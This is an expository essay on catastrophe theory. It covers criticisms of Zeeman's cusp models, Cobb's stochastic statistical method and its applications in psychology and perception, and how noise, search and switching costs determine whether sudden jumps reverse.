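John Guckenheimer, a specialist in dynamical systems, raised a related difficulty in 1973, before the public quarrel. He pointed out that time cannot be one of the controls in a gradient system. The theorem permits any smooth relabelling of the controls, including one that mixes time with position, after which "before" and "after" may lose their meaning. This undermines Zeeman's argument from the four dimensions of space and time. Thom answered that a catastrophe can be part of a larger system that includes time, provided that the larger system crosses the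 folds at an angle rather than touching them tangentially. Rosser accepts this answer in principle but thinks it would be very hard to establish in practice. Despite his objection, Guckenheimer was one of those who wrote to *Nature* in support of the theory.

### Putting numbers on alienation

Critics of the dog model objected that aggression is too complicated for a single number. Stewart replies that the single number follows from the theorem. Even if a dog's aggression took a thousand variables to describe, with two controls the jump would occur in one combination of those variables, and almost any other combination should show it too. This is correct if the theorem's conditions hold, and it would let an experimenter choose whatever is easiest to record. Stewart remarks that a physicist can purify copper and hold its temperature constant, but "no one has yet been able to purify a dog",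 and he admits that the practical value of the reduction is unclear.

The reply also does not help with the controls, which the modeller has to identify and measure. In the study of Gartree prison, Zeeman and his colleagues measured alienation as the sum of punishment and segregation, and tension as the sum of sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Nothing known about prisons shows that a welfare visit indicates as much tension as a report of sickness, and different weights would move the points on the control plane. Rosser judges most of the criticism of the study's variables and statistics to be valid.

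Some predictions do not need a proper scale. "Fighting stops at a lower threat than it started" can be true or false even if threat is only a ranking, because any increasing relabelling of threat leaves the two thresholds in the same order. The number of peaks in a graph of behaviour, however, can change with the scale. If scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1, replacing each score s by sin(πs/2) makes them pile up at both ends, so that animals with no typical mood seem to have two. Since Zeeman's method started from two-peaked graphs, an arbitrary scale could produce the evidence on which a model rests.

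Stewart argues that measurement is difficult in all social science and that catastrophe models make it no harder. That is true of defining the variables but less true of counting the peaks in a distribution, because a researcher who only compares averages does not depend on the distribution's shape in the same way.

### Restating the jump

The most quoted charge is that the catastrophes only restate that discontinuities exist. Arnold made a similar point with a mock model, described in the book review *V. I. Arnold, Catastrophe Theory*, in which a scientist whose enthusiasm grows faster than their technique suffers a catastrophe. The story is as plausible as many that his contemporaries published, which suggests that the cusp need contribute little to them.

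Stewart thought that the charge would also condemn useful laws such as Ohm's. Ohm's law restates the measurements that led to it, but it gave physicists the concept of resistance, which let them ask how resistance varies between materials. Similarly, researchers have to notice a hysteresis loop before they can ask how its size varies between species.

His best evidence comes from the prediction that a territorial fish should start fighting at one distance and stop at another. Colgan, Nowell and Stokes tested this in 1980 in Lake Opinicon, Ontario, by staging attacks on pumpkinseed sunfish with a wooden dummy. A fish attacked once the dummy came within about 13 centimetres of the nest, and kept attacking until the dummy had withdrawn to about 18. The researchers then saw what this could mean for the spacing of nests. If one fish's outer perimeter touches its neighbour's inner one, a strip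 remains between the nests where a passing fish provokes neither owner. At the measured distances, the nests would be 31 centimetres apart and the strip 5 centimetres wide. According to Stewart, this idea was new to the subject.

In one medical case, a cusp model led to a treatment. Surgeons treat an overactive thyroid by removing part of it, and about one patient in three later develops signs of an underactive one, because the pituitary gland has stopped responding to the hormone that should stimulate it. Fritz Seif, at the University of Tübingen, found in 422 measurements that this responsiveness had two peaks at some hormone levels and one at others, and he proposed a cusp. If the pituitary has two stable states, a temporary push should be enough to restore its response, so Seif injected thyrotropin, a hormone the pituitary normally releases, until the pituitary jumped back to its responsive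 state, and then stopped. With only one stable state, the benefit should have faded after the last injection. Stewart reports that the cure worked, but gives neither the number of patients nor a comparison group.

These cases answer the charge for hysteresis, since the return path was not part of the original observation. They are weaker evidence for a cusp. A loop needs only two folds, and a simpler theory in which a fish's anger takes time to subside might also predict two distances. To support a cusp specifically, an experimenter would have to vary a second control and show that the loop shrinks and closes.

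### Where the predictions come from

Even with a correct cusp surface, when a system will jump depends on whether it follows the delay convention, staying in its valley until the valley vanishes, or the Maxwell convention, moving at once to the deepest valley. The theorem does not determine which convention applies, so a modeller who predicts hysteresis has added an assumption.

Stewart and the psychologist Peter Peregoy tested this assumption with ambiguous drawings that people can see either as a man's face or as a kneeling woman. They varied the details in two directions to make a grid of pictures. When they showed the pictures in random order, a cusp surface fitted students' ratings better than any linear model did. When they showed the pictures in sequence, people tended to hold on to their original interpretation on the first pass, as the delay convention requires. On a second pass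 in the opposite direction, people typically switched close to the Maxwell point or before it. Stewart concluded that they had learned to anticipate the change.

Both sides could cite this result in their favour. Stewart argued that without the cusp, nobody would have thought to look for two surfaces and ask how people move between them. A critic could answer that the same surface would have been consistent with either outcome. The finding matters beyond the dispute because it implies that a hysteresis loop in human behaviour can shrink with experience while the underlying conditions stay the same.

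The choice of controls gives a modeller still more freedom. Alexander Woodcock modelled political revolutions with a cusp whose controls were political control and popular involvement. In his model, high involvement always seemed to bring a dictatorship to the brink of revolution. Tulloch, in *Does catastrophe theory represent a major development in mathematics?*, notes that many historians would disagree, since involvement sometimes stabilises a dictatorship, as in the early years of Nazi rule. The model therefore made a claim that evidence could contradict. But Tulloch defends such models by arguing that they only offer insights and that a researcher can try other variables. That defence allows a modeller to keep the cusp however often its applications fail.

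Sussmann and Zahler argued more generally that one can fit some surface to any set of points, and so can never confirm a global shape from local data. Rosser replies that this would rule out confidence tests for every nonlinear model in economics. Stewart concedes part of the argument, noting that a circle and a pair of crossed lines can both pass exactly through the four corners of a square, and only further data can separate them. A researcher can still reasonably ask whether a cusp fits better than specified rivals. Casetti, in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, attributes much of the hostility to simple illustrations not designed for statistical testing, and better designs followed.

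### Thom accepts the criticism

Thom eventually agreed with Zeeman's critics about the practical failings of the models, writing in 1983 that their main criticism was "in essence well founded". He could concede this because he had never shared Zeeman's hopes for measurement. In *History of Mathematics*, Deakin (2006), who arranged Thom's visit to Australia in 1976, traces this attitude to structuralism, an approach from linguistics and anthropology. In one example from anthropology, a few axioms about marriage and descent generate a list of possible clan systems. An anthropologist can place a society on the list without explaining why it has that system rather than another.

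Sussmann recognised that Thom's applied work was a different enterprise. He left nearly all of it out of his 1976 paper, on the ground that his own view of science was "neo-positivist" and Popperian, meaning that he expected a theory to risk refutation. Thom did not take it as an insult that the theory was said to yield only analogies. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Catastrophe Theory Quotes*, he calls classifying analogous situations the theory's proper aim. In an interview excerpted in Solving for Pattern's *On René Thom, attractors, and metaphors* (2014), he says that creating a metaphor where there was nothing before is already progress.

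A later philosophical defence, *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, also grants that the practical results are limited and asks readers to judge the theory by its implications for knowledge. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help anyone determine whether a particular change will reverse. Thom's preference for form over mechanism also led him into error at least once. He denied that the genetic code could explain how an embryo takes shape, and clashed with Francis Crick over it. Deakin, though sympathetic, sides with Crick, because genes can switch one another on and off.

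### The fall in reputation, and Rosser's appeal

None of the objections undermined the mathematics. Thom's theorem has a rigorous proof, which the critics did not dispute. Arnold continued to develop the wider theory of singularities, and in *Mathematical Models of Catastrophes. Control of Catastrohic Processes*, Arnold, Davydov and colleagues still recommend trying it on phenomena in all areas of science, because smooth mappings occur everywhere. The objections about the lack of a potential and the invented control variables count against particular applications, chiefly behavioural ones, but do not apply to optics or buckling beams. Vague variables and uncertain fit are problems for any qualitative model of people, including those that do not use catastrophe theory.

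The fall in reputation was less selective. In *The Crash of Catastrophe Theory*, Szpiro (2006) says that the theory disappeared from the scholarly literature as abruptly as the events it described. In the 1990s the science writer John Horgan used it as his prime example of an intellectual fad. Rosser found in 2003 that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned it for a decade. Some of the disappearance was only a change of name. Tim Poston and Stewart had already observed in 1978 that the theory was dissolving as its techniques became part of ordinary scientific practice (quoted in Tulloch).

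Rosser argued in a 2007 paper that economists had rejected sound work along with the bad. One of his examples is Hal Varian's 1979 model of the business cycle. National income adjusts quickly, the capital stock changes slowly, and investment rises with income along an S-shaped curve, so income can have two stable levels. Varian made wealth the splitting factor. In an ordinary recession, income drops to the lower level and later jumps back. If wealth changes enough in the slump, the two levels merge and income has to recover gradually, as in a depression. The cusp follows from stated economic assumptions, and a potential exists automatically because there is only one fast variable. The mathematical objections therefore do not apply to this model, although that does not show that real economies behave this way.

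Rosser is especially critical of the attack on Zeeman's stock-market model. Zahler and Sussmann had called the model unscientific because its speculators, who buy when prices are rising, lack rational expectations, meaning that they do not make the best use of the available information. In 1977 many economists would have agreed. After the Dow Jones average fell by 22 per cent on 19 October 1987, models with several kinds of trader, some of them trend-followers, became respectable and later commonplace. Many of these models support Zeeman's central idea that a market's stability depends on the balance between trend-followers and traders who look to underlying value, but few use catastrophe theory, so they support his account of traders more than his method.

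The strongest support for Rosser's wider case may be a 2003 paper by Florian Wagener that never mentions catastrophe theory. Wagener studied how a society should manage a polluted lake with two possible long-run outcomes. He found that a type of cusp Thom had described in 1972 guarantees a point at which the best policy switches from one outcome to the other.

### Questions for a new model

The report containing Stewart's replies advised the US Navy's research office to fund catastrophe models of social behaviour only if the researchers named their variables, argued that the model was plausible, and specified which variables they could measure and how.

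- Where does the potential, or the rule of motion, come from? Varian derived his from assumptions about saving and investment, while Zeeman inferred the dog's from the behaviour that it was meant to explain.
- Has anyone moved the controls in both directions? A jump on the way out does not by itself show that there is a loop.
- Is there evidence for the second control? A fold is enough for hysteresis, so a claim about a cusp needs a condition that makes the loop narrow and close.
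- Would the prediction survive a different choice of axes? In the war model, whether rising costs end the fighting depends on an assumption that the theorem does not supply.
- Why should the system wait until its valley vanishes? People who have been through the change before may jump early, as Stewart's students did.
- What remains if Thom's theorem is taken out? If every prediction remains, the model should stand or fall on its ordinary assumptions, and the theorem lends it no extra authority.
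- What result would lead the modeller to give up the cusp, and not just to exchange one control for another?

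## The statistical defence: testing a cusp against data

Many researchers who took up the cusp after the 1970s accept much of the criticism of Zeeman's models. They think the models failed because nobody had a method for fitting a cusp to noisy measurements and comparing it with a rival model. The 1983 report for the US Office of Naval Research found that "practically nothing has been done" on the statistics of catastrophes, and recommended funding such work for five to ten years. Loren Cobb, one of the report's contributors, had already published the central idea.

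### From a landscape to a distribution

In Thom's theory a system at rest sits exactly at the bottom of its valley. People's scores scatter, so Cobb added random pushes to the rule of motion:

dx = −V′(x) dt + σ dW

Here dW stands for a stream of small, independent random pushes, and σ for their strength. The pushes change the state and can carry it over a ridge, whereas measurement error affects only the recorded value.

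Nobody can predict where one such system will be at a given moment. It is possible, though, to work out how a large number of them will spread over the same landscape once the spread has stopped changing. Let p(x) be the density of systems at x. The slope carries them downhill at the rate −V′p, and the random pushes carry them from crowded places to emptier ones at the rate −(σ²/2)p′. When the spread has settled, the two flows cancel everywhere, so p′/p = −2V′/σ². Integrating gives

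p(x) ∝ exp[−2V(x)/σ²] = exp[2(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4)/σ²]

The distribution has a peak at each valley and a trough at the ridge. At a = 0 and b = 3, the peaks are about 90 times as high as the trough if σ is 1, but about three times as high if σ is 2. Grasman and colleagues write the formula without the factor of 2. This does not affect the fit, because a set of scores does not allow separate estimates of the strength of the noise and the scale of x.

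The formula contains the present values of a and b but not their past values. At a = 1, b = 3 and σ = 1, the right-hand peak is nearly a thousand times as high as the left-hand one, even though a system that started in the left valley might stay there for a long time. Anyone who fits this density assumes that the noise has had time to spread the population between the valleys. If the system had that much time at every step as a and b changed, a hysteresis loop would shrink or disappear. The method can therefore detect the two valleys, but it cannot detect the loop directly.

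### Fitting the surface to people

People differ in their circumstances, so each person needs their own a and b. Cobb made both into weighted sums of measured variables, as in ordinary regression. Grasman and colleagues' software package, *cusp*, written for the statistical language R, treats the state in the same way:

x = w₀ + w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + …
a = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + …
b = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + …

The Ys measure the behaviour and the Xs measure the conditions. A researcher can enter the same X in both lower lines and see from the estimates whether it tilts the landscape, splits it or does neither. This removes some of the freedom modellers had in the 1970s, when they assigned the two roles by judgement.

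The package estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. Any trial set of weights gives each person a density curve, and the height of that curve at the person's actual score measures how well the weights fit that score. The program multiplies the heights together and adjusts the weights to make the product as large as possible. A score in the trough between two peaks lowers the product, so people in the supposedly inaccessible middle count as evidence against the cusp.

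Two other methods lacked this safeguard. One, GEMCAT, looked for scores close to any equilibrium, including unstable ones. Its designers demonstrated it with 50 invented cases, 11 of which lay at unstable equilibria. The other, Stephen Guastello's polynomial regression, predicts the change between two scores partly from the first score. If both scores are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the first still accounts for half the variance of the difference, because it is part of the difference. Guastello found that his method explained 55 per cent of the variance in random data. Grasman and colleagues reject his argument that the random numbers therefore conformed to a catastrophe.

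Cobb set three conditions for accepting a cusp. It should fit substantially better than a linear regression. The weight on the behaviour, and at least one weight on a condition, should differ significantly from zero. And at least 10 per cent of the cases should lie inside the wedge where two stable states coexist. Pascal Hartelman, who wrote an earlier version of the software, thought the last condition too lenient and proposed a second rival, the logistic curve:

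x = 1/(1 + exp(−a/b²)) + error

The logistic curve is smooth and has no folds, but it can be arbitrarily steep. Its slope at the midpoint is 1/(4b²), which is 0.25 when b is 1 and 25 when b is 0.1. If a cusp model fits the data better than a straight line, that shows only that the response is nonlinear. If it also fits better than the logistic curve, it has outperformed a model in which change can be rapid but there is only one state at every point.

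### Attitudes to profit-sharing

The best-documented application is *Sudden transitions in attitudes* (2003), a study of political attitudes by van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt. They proposed that information moves a person's attitude in one direction or the other, and that involvement determines whether the attitude changes gradually or abruptly. Someone who cares little about an issue should shift a little with each new argument, while someone who cares a great deal should resist argument for a long time and then suddenly change sides if the case becomes strong enough.

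About 3,000 Dutch respondents used a five-point scale to say whether the government should force companies to share profits equally between workers and shareholders. The researchers used political orientation, from 1 (left) to 10 (right), as the normal factor, and total score on a 12-item political involvement scale as the splitting factor. They compared a series of models on 1,387 of the respondents. Grasman and colleagues later refitted the best model, which let involvement affect both a and b. The table compares it with the alternatives by AIC and BIC, which fall as fit improves and rise with each added parameter, so lower is better.

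| Model | Variance explained | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.13 | 3997.6 | 4018.5 |
| Logistic | 0.16 | 3954.5 | 3985.9 |
| Cusp | −0.10 | 3623.8 | 3660.4 |

The weights largely matched the theory. Orientation clearly affected a (0.46, with a standard error of 0.06), and involvement clearly affected b (0.23, with a standard error of 0.03). Involvement also had a weak, non-significant effect on a. The 2003 study noted that involvement might be correlated with attitude, and called for better measures of both factors.

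The negative figure for variance explained is not evidence against the model. When a distribution has two peaks, its average lies in the trough between them, so the package measures each person's error from the nearest peak instead. In a lopsided distribution, the typical distance from the peak can exceed the typical distance from the average, which makes the figure negative. Grasman and colleagues advise ignoring it and using AIC and BIC.

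The cusp scores more than 300 points better than its rivals on those measures. A BIC difference d corresponds roughly to odds of exp(d/2) if the two models started out equally likely, so the odds here would exceed 10⁷⁰ to one. Yet the refit put only 52 of the 1,387 respondents, fewer than 4 per cent, inside the wedge, well short of Cobb's 10 per cent. So few people are unlikely to account for so large a gap, much of which probably comes from the other 96 per cent. For them, the cusp model has a single peak that can be flat or lopsided, while its rivals assume bell-shaped errors, which suit five-point answers badly. The study supports the idea that involvement changes the shape of the distribution, but it gives only weak evidence that many of these people had two stable attitudes available to them.

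An older survey shows the splitting more plainly. In the 1940s, Samuel Stouffer's team asked people to rate their attitude to demobilisation from 0 to 6 and say how strongly they felt about their answer. The ratings form a single hump among people with weak feelings and two humps among those with strong feelings. Van der Maas fitted a cusp to the data in *Transitions in complex systems*, a Santa Fe Institute textbook chapter, and found that intensity of feeling affected only the splitting factor. One objection is that people who feel strongly choose the ends of a scale almost by definition, which would produce two humps without any sudden change in attitude.

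### Eight flags

Before accepting a cusp model, Grasman and colleagues want qualitative signs of a cusp and a theory that explains why the system should have a potential, as well as a good fit. The signs are those the physicist Robert Gilmore called catastrophe flags. The first five in the table are Zeeman's five properties, and the other three appear close to a fold.

| Flag | What a researcher looks for | Data needed |
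|---|---|---|
| Bimodality | Two peaks in the scores | A snapshot of many people |
| Inaccessible middle | Few scores between the peaks, and no ability to stay there | A snapshot for the gap, an experiment for the instability |
| Divergence | One peak at low b and two at high b | A snapshot of people with different values of b, or an experiment that raises b |
| Sudden jump | A large change between one measurement and the next | Repeated measurements as a moves one way |
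| Hysteresis | Jumps at different values of a on the way up and down | Repeated measurements as a moves slowly both ways |
| Slow recovery | A longer return after a small disturbance | Repeated measurements as the system nears a fold |
| Larger response | A bigger effect from the same small disturbance | The same, with deliberate disturbances |
| Growing variance | Wider fluctuations | Repeated measurements as the system nears a fold |

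Hysteresis is the only flag that requires moving the control in both directions and the only one that directly shows whether restoring the old conditions restores the old behaviour. Some researchers use the last three flags to try to forecast jumps.

Some flags are much stronger evidence than others. One patient reported depressive symptoms weekly while gradually coming off an antidepressant, on a schedule hidden from both patient and researchers. A statistical test found a jump at week 18 (p = 0.005). That rules out a steady decline, but a smooth and rapid worsening could produce much the same record. Van der Maas explains that an experimenter could tell the two apart by holding the control variable fixed halfway through the change. If the change is merely fast, the system stays at an intermediate value, because such values are stable, whereas in a true jump it keeps moving until it reaches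 the other stable state. It would be unethical to run that test on a patient relapsing into depression.

Bimodality is easier to test, and van der Maas treats it as necessary but not sufficient. He found it among children who were asked to predict how high water would rise in a glass of a different shape, a task that Jean Piaget's theory links to a sudden transition in reasoning. He also looked for it repeatedly in measures of arithmetic learning, found nothing convincing, and reconsidered the hypothesis that arithmetic develops in jumps. Critics of the 1970s models had doubted that any result would lead a modeller to drop a cusp, but the arithmetic result at least counted heavily against one.

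### Asking people to stay in the middle

The Santa Fe Institute chapter describes a direct test of inaccessibility by Gilles Dutilh and colleagues (2011), in which participants decided quickly whether strings of letters were words. On the standard account, people gather evidence until it reaches a boundary and trade accuracy for speed by lowering that boundary, so anyone can settle at 75 per cent correct. The rival hypothesis was a cusp with two modes, responding slowly to the letters and guessing fast, with no stable state between them.

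The experimenters paid people to finish each series as close as possible to 75 per cent correct, with a much smaller reward for speed. Participants met the target by switching between guessing and responding properly, even when the instructions described the boundary account. They apparently could not hold a state between the two. Researchers in the same programme also found two peaks in response times, and hysteresis as the pressure for speed rose and fell. The two theories predicted different behaviour in advance, so this is better evidence than comparing how well they fit the data afterwards.

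### Hysteresis in apparent motion

Perception is a good area for testing the cusp model because an experimenter can set the control variables exactly. In a motion quartet, two lights flash at diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle, followed by two at the other corners. The viewer sees the lights move either up and down or from side to side, though nothing on the screen supports one interpretation over the other. The normal factor is the rectangle's height-to-width ratio.

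Ploeger, van der Maas and Hartelman (2002), in *Stochastic catastrophe analysis of switches in the perception of apparent motion*, studied 16 people in two experiments, one with the quartet and one that varied brightness contrast. As the quartet's ratio slowly rose or fell, people kept their current interpretation past the point where they would have switched if the ratio had been changing in the opposite direction.

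Slow reporting could produce the same result. Suppose that perception always flips at a ratio of 1, but the viewer takes a second to notice and press a button. The reported switch would then come above 1 on the way up and below 1 on the way down, and a plot of the reports would show a loop even though perception had none. The researchers therefore ended trials at different ratios and had people respond only after each trial ended. If viewers report a flip in trials that end at 1.2 but not in trials that end at 1.1, the flip happened between those ratios, however slowly they respond.

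Each experiment had one part that varied only the normal factor and another that also varied a possible splitting factor. The second part matters most for testing a cusp, because two folds can produce hysteresis without ever meeting at one. A cusp should also produce divergence, where some condition takes perception from one stable interpretation to two. Ploeger and colleagues derived that prediction from the theory, and their data supported it. They also tested their models with a fitting algorithm for stochastic catastrophes. Sixteen people is a small sample for estimating weights, though this matters less when each person goes through the sequence in both directions. The study shows hysteresis in perception within a trial, and the same design would be far harder to use on convictions that take years to form.

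### What happens when the scale changes

Van der Maas writes, in the Santa Fe Institute's *Epilogue* to the same textbook, that the flags and Cobb's method together effectively answer the major criticisms. However, Cobb's method does not solve the problem of arbitrary scales. A smooth change of scale preserves Thom's valleys but may not preserve the peaks of a distribution, so whether a cusp fits can depend on whether the data are raw scores, logarithms or ranks.

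*Transformation Invariant Stochastic Catastrophe Theory* (Wagenmakers, Molenaar and colleagues, 2005) proposes multiplying the density of scores by the local strength of the noise to remove the effect of the measurement scale. Stretching the scale around a value lowers the density there but increases the noise by the same factor, so the product stays the same. A researcher can estimate this product from a time series by counting how often the series crosses each level. The count does not depend on the scale, because when a series crosses 100, its logarithm crosses log 100 at the same moment.

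The remedy requires data collected over time, but most psychological data sets contain only one measurement per person. For those, Grasman and colleagues argue from experience that Cobb's original method works well enough. This argument is weak for a variable such as alienation, which has no natural scale, but stronger for a physical measurement, where there are independent reasons to prefer one unit.

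### Snapshots and paths

A survey that measures everyone once cannot show that anyone jumped. If half a population had always held one view and the other half its opposite, the distribution of answers would have two peaks, and a cusp could fit it well even if nobody ever changed their view. Using the fit to predict what one person will do requires assuming that the same surface describes everyone.

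Cernevicius (2022), in *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences*, a student thesis at the University of Groningen, lists recurring faults in published fits. Samples are often too small, although in Hartelman's simulations the fits needed hundreds of cases and showed some bias even then. Some researchers apply a procedure designed for cross-sectional data to time series. Others compare the cusp only with a straight line, or choose it because its AIC or BIC is better by a few points. By the rule given above, a BIC advantage of 4 means odds of about seven to one, without adjusting for choices made during the analysis. The thesis also found that, depending on its starting values, the program sometimes estimated the weights badly wrong in simulated data.

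Defenders have looked for ways to account for change over time again. Chow and colleagues (2015), in *The cusp catastrophe model as cross-sectional and longitudinal mixture structural equation models*, recast the cusp as a mixture of regimes that people can switch between, which lets the model use repeated measurements of the same person. Cernevicius objects that their model imitates only the rudimentary features of a cusp.

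Ecologists with many short records face a similar problem. *Reconstructing ecological community dynamics from limited observations* (2025) describes a way to estimate, from each record, which direction the system tends to move from a given state and how strong the noise is. Pooling the records gives the shape of the landscape even if none of them contains a jump, and the researchers use that shape to calculate how long noise would take to push the system out of its valley. They tested the method on data simulated from a cusp. Estimates of the tipping point's location can differ widely, so the method is best at giving a lower bound on that escape time. A psychologist could collect such data by measuring several hundred people a few times each.

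### Cusp modelling since 2025

Cobb's method is still used. In June 2026, Grasman released a new version of the R package *Cusp-Catastrophe Model Fitting Using Maximum Likelihood*, which includes the linear and logistic comparisons.

A recent application to population data shows why the comparisons still matter. *A Novel Nonlinear Fertility Catastrophe Model Based on Thom's Differential Equations* (2025) adds Cobb's noise term to a fertility model and associates positive values of the splitting factor, b, with catastrophic events. It tests for such events by checking whether the two control parameters are statistically significant. But a positive b only makes two stable states possible, and a population outside the wedge has just one, however significant the parameters. Significant parameters also do not rule out a steep logistic curve.

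van der Meer, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Cascades Across the Visual Field*, use the cusp differently. When several ambiguous figures are in view at once, people's interpretations of them tend to be linked, an effect known as perceptual coupling. The researchers put cusp dynamics at the core of a model that also includes attention, connections between the figures and influences from higher levels of processing, and they use it to simulate the timing of the coupling. Their model specifies how the state moves, where a fit to a snapshot gives only the places in which it tends to rest. An experimenter can compare the simulated sequence of switches with the sequence that a viewer reports.

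## Whether a sudden jump must be hard to reverse

Whether a jump will reverse depends on both where a system can rest and how its state moves between those resting places. The delay convention assumes that the state stays in its valley until the valley vanishes, so in the b = 3 cusp it jumps at a = 2 when a is rising and at a = −2 when a is falling. If the state is instead always in the deepest valley, as the Maxwell convention assumes, it jumps at a = 0 in both directions, and a very small change in a could undo a jump that had just happened.

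The easily reversed jump is also the larger one. At a = 0, x goes from −1.73 to 1.73, a distance of 3.46, compared with 3 under the delay convention. The size and suddenness of a change therefore don't indicate how hard it will be to reverse.

*Catastrophic Phase Transitions and Early Warnings in a Spatial Ecological Model* (Fernández and Fort, 2009) describes the two conventions as the extremes of a continuum. A system's place on that continuum depends on how far the system can search for a better state, how much noise disturbs it and how fast conditions change.

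### Searching and climbing

Suppose x is an agent's choice and −V is its payoff, so deeper valleys of V give higher payoffs. An agent that compares every option and takes the best one follows the Maxwell convention. Its choice changes abruptly at a = 0, but its choice at any value of a does not depend on earlier values of a.

An agent that improves only by small steps follows the delay convention. At a = 1, its payoff in the left valley is 0.61 and the best option's is 4.06, but the first steps towards the better option all lower its payoff. It therefore goes round the full hysteresis loop.

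An agent that can examine every option within some distance of its present one falls between these two. At a = 1, the nearest option beyond the ridge that is as good as the left valley is about 1.9 away. An agent that can search that far will therefore switch at a = 1 and switch back at a = −1, which halves the width of the loop. An agent that can search only 1.3 away will wait until a = 1.5. Searching farther therefore narrows the loop even when the payoffs stay the same. Something similar may have happened to Stewart and Peregoy's students, who switched earlier on their second pass through the ambiguous drawings.

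Kergosien (1986), in *Local Versus Global Minima, Hysteresis, Multiple Meanings*, makes the same distinction between agents and physical systems. A physical system has no outside information with which to compare its possible states, so whether it occupies a local or a global minimum depends on time scale and temperature. Some economic agents do have that information, but they may still depend on what others choose, and a group can be stuck even if every member is choosing well.

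### Escape over the ridge

Noise can carry a system to a deeper valley without any search. At a = 0 and b = 3, the ridge is 2.25 higher than the floor of either valley. If the state receives random pushes of strength σ, as in Cobb's equation, a run of pushes will eventually be large enough to carry it over the ridge.

Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for the average wait, which mathematicians fully proved for systems with several state variables only in 2004. With one state variable and weak noise, it is

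T ≈ [2π / √(V″(valley) × |V″(ridge)|)] × exp(2ΔV/σ²)

where ΔV is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. The curvature here is 6 at the valley floor and −3 at the ridge, so

T ≈ (2π/√18) × exp(4.5/σ²)

This gives a wait of about 133 time units when σ is 1, and about 10⁸ when σ is 0.5. Halving the noise makes the wait more than 700,000 times longer, although the landscape is the same. By comparison, a state slightly displaced from the valley floor covers most of the distance back in a sixth of a time unit.

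Waiting times vary widely around this average. They are approximately exponentially distributed, so about 37 per cent of systems are still in their original valley after the average time has passed. A system that has stayed that long is no more likely to leave soon than it was at the start. A long stay in one state is therefore weak evidence that the state is the best one available.

Tilting the landscape makes crossing much slower in one direction than in the other. At a = 1 and σ = 0.5, crossing from the left valley to the right takes about 1,000 time units on average, and crossing back takes about 7 × 10¹⁴. In practice, a system that has crossed will not return by chance while a = 1.

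### Noise and the speed of change

Robert Gilmore, the physicist who described the catastrophe flags, worked out when each convention applies in *Catastrophe Time Scales and Conventions* (1979). He compared how long the state takes to settle in a valley, how long it takes to escape from one by chance, and how long the controls take to change appreciably. If the controls change slowly compared with settling but quickly compared with escape, the state has no time to cross the ridge, and the delay convention applies. If they change slowly even compared with escape, the state has time to reach the deeper valley, and the Maxwell convention applies.

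The escape formula can show how a system passes from one convention to the other. The table gives rough estimates for b = 3 and σ = 0.5 when the parameter a rises steadily from well below zero. The second column gives the value of a by which half of such systems have jumped.

| Time for a to rise by 1 | Typical value of a at the jump |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 0.7 |

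The jump back happens at the corresponding negative values of a, so the loop is about 3 units wide in the fastest of these sweeps and 1.5 in the slowest. Slowing the sweep tenfold makes the jump happen only about a quarter of a unit earlier. For the jump to happen as close to the Maxwell point as a = 0.1, the sweep would have to take roughly 200 million time units per unit of a. With σ = 1, however, a sweep that takes 1,000 time units per unit of a is slow enough for the system to cross the ridge repeatedly near a = 0, and the loop almost disappears.

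A system can have a hysteresis loop on one time scale and none on another, so a claim that a change is hard to reverse needs to include a time period, such as a week or a decade.

Fernández and Fort write that very slow change favours the delay convention and quicker change favours the Maxwell convention. For a system with steady noise, the escape argument gives the opposite result, since a slower sweep allows more time for crossing. Their other claim, that large disturbances bring a system closer to the Maxwell convention, is safer. For example, water carefully heated past its boiling point boils at once if disturbed.

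They also simulated a large disturbance in a model of a grazed population. The population has a high and a low stable level, and the control is the consumption rate, c. In the equations for a uniform landscape with a carrying capacity of 7.5, the population collapses at c of about 2.02, and the point of equal depth is at 1.915. In the simulation, the carrying capacity dropped suddenly to 6 when c was 1.68, then recovered to 7.5 by the time c reached 1.915. The population fell to the low level and stayed there.

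Fernández and Fort interpret this as a change from the delay to the Maxwell convention. The delay convention can also explain it, because at a carrying capacity of 6 the high level vanishes once c passes about 1.69. On that interpretation, the population stayed in its valley until the temporary shock made the valley disappear early. On either interpretation, a brief change in a second condition can cause a lasting collapse well before the first condition reaches its usual threshold.

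### When switching is expensive

An agent that knows all its options and chooses perfectly can still show a hysteresis loop if switching carries a penalty. Suppose an agent in the b = 3 landscape can see both valleys but moves only when the gain exceeds a penalty of 3.45. The difference in depth reaches 3.45 at a = 1 and a = −1, so the agent switches there instead of at a = 0. It could cross the ridge at any time, but between a = −1 and a = 1 the gain is smaller than the penalty.

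Uncertainty about the future can make this gap much wider. The economist Avinash Dixit studied this effect in firms deciding when to enter or leave a market. In one example, a firm can make one unit a year at a running cost of 1. Entry costs 4, which the firm can never recover, and leaving is free. At an interest rate of 2.5 per cent, the entry cost is equivalent to 0.1 a year. If the firm expected today's price to last for ever, it would enter at any price above 1.1 and leave at any price below 1.

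In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, Dixit (1989) instead assumes that the price follows a random walk. An idle firm then has a valuable option to enter later, which it gives up by entering now. At a price of 1.2, entry would be profitable if the price held, but a firm that waits avoids losing the entry cost of 4 if the price falls. An active firm has a similar reason to stay at a price of 0.9. It loses 0.1 a year, but if it leaves and the price recovers, it will have to pay the 4 again to re-enter.

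The firm's best policy is to enter at one trigger price and exit at a lower one. At each trigger, the values of being active and being idle differ by the cost of switching, and both values change at the same rate with respect to the price. If the price has no trend and typically moves by 10 per cent a year, Dixit's equations give this firm an entry trigger of 1.47 and an exit trigger of 0.77.

| | Enter above | Leave below | Gap |
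|---|---|---|---|
| Price expected to stay the same, entry cost 4 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Price uncertain, entry cost 4 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Price expected to stay the same, entry cost 0.4 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Price uncertain, entry cost 0.4 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.30 |

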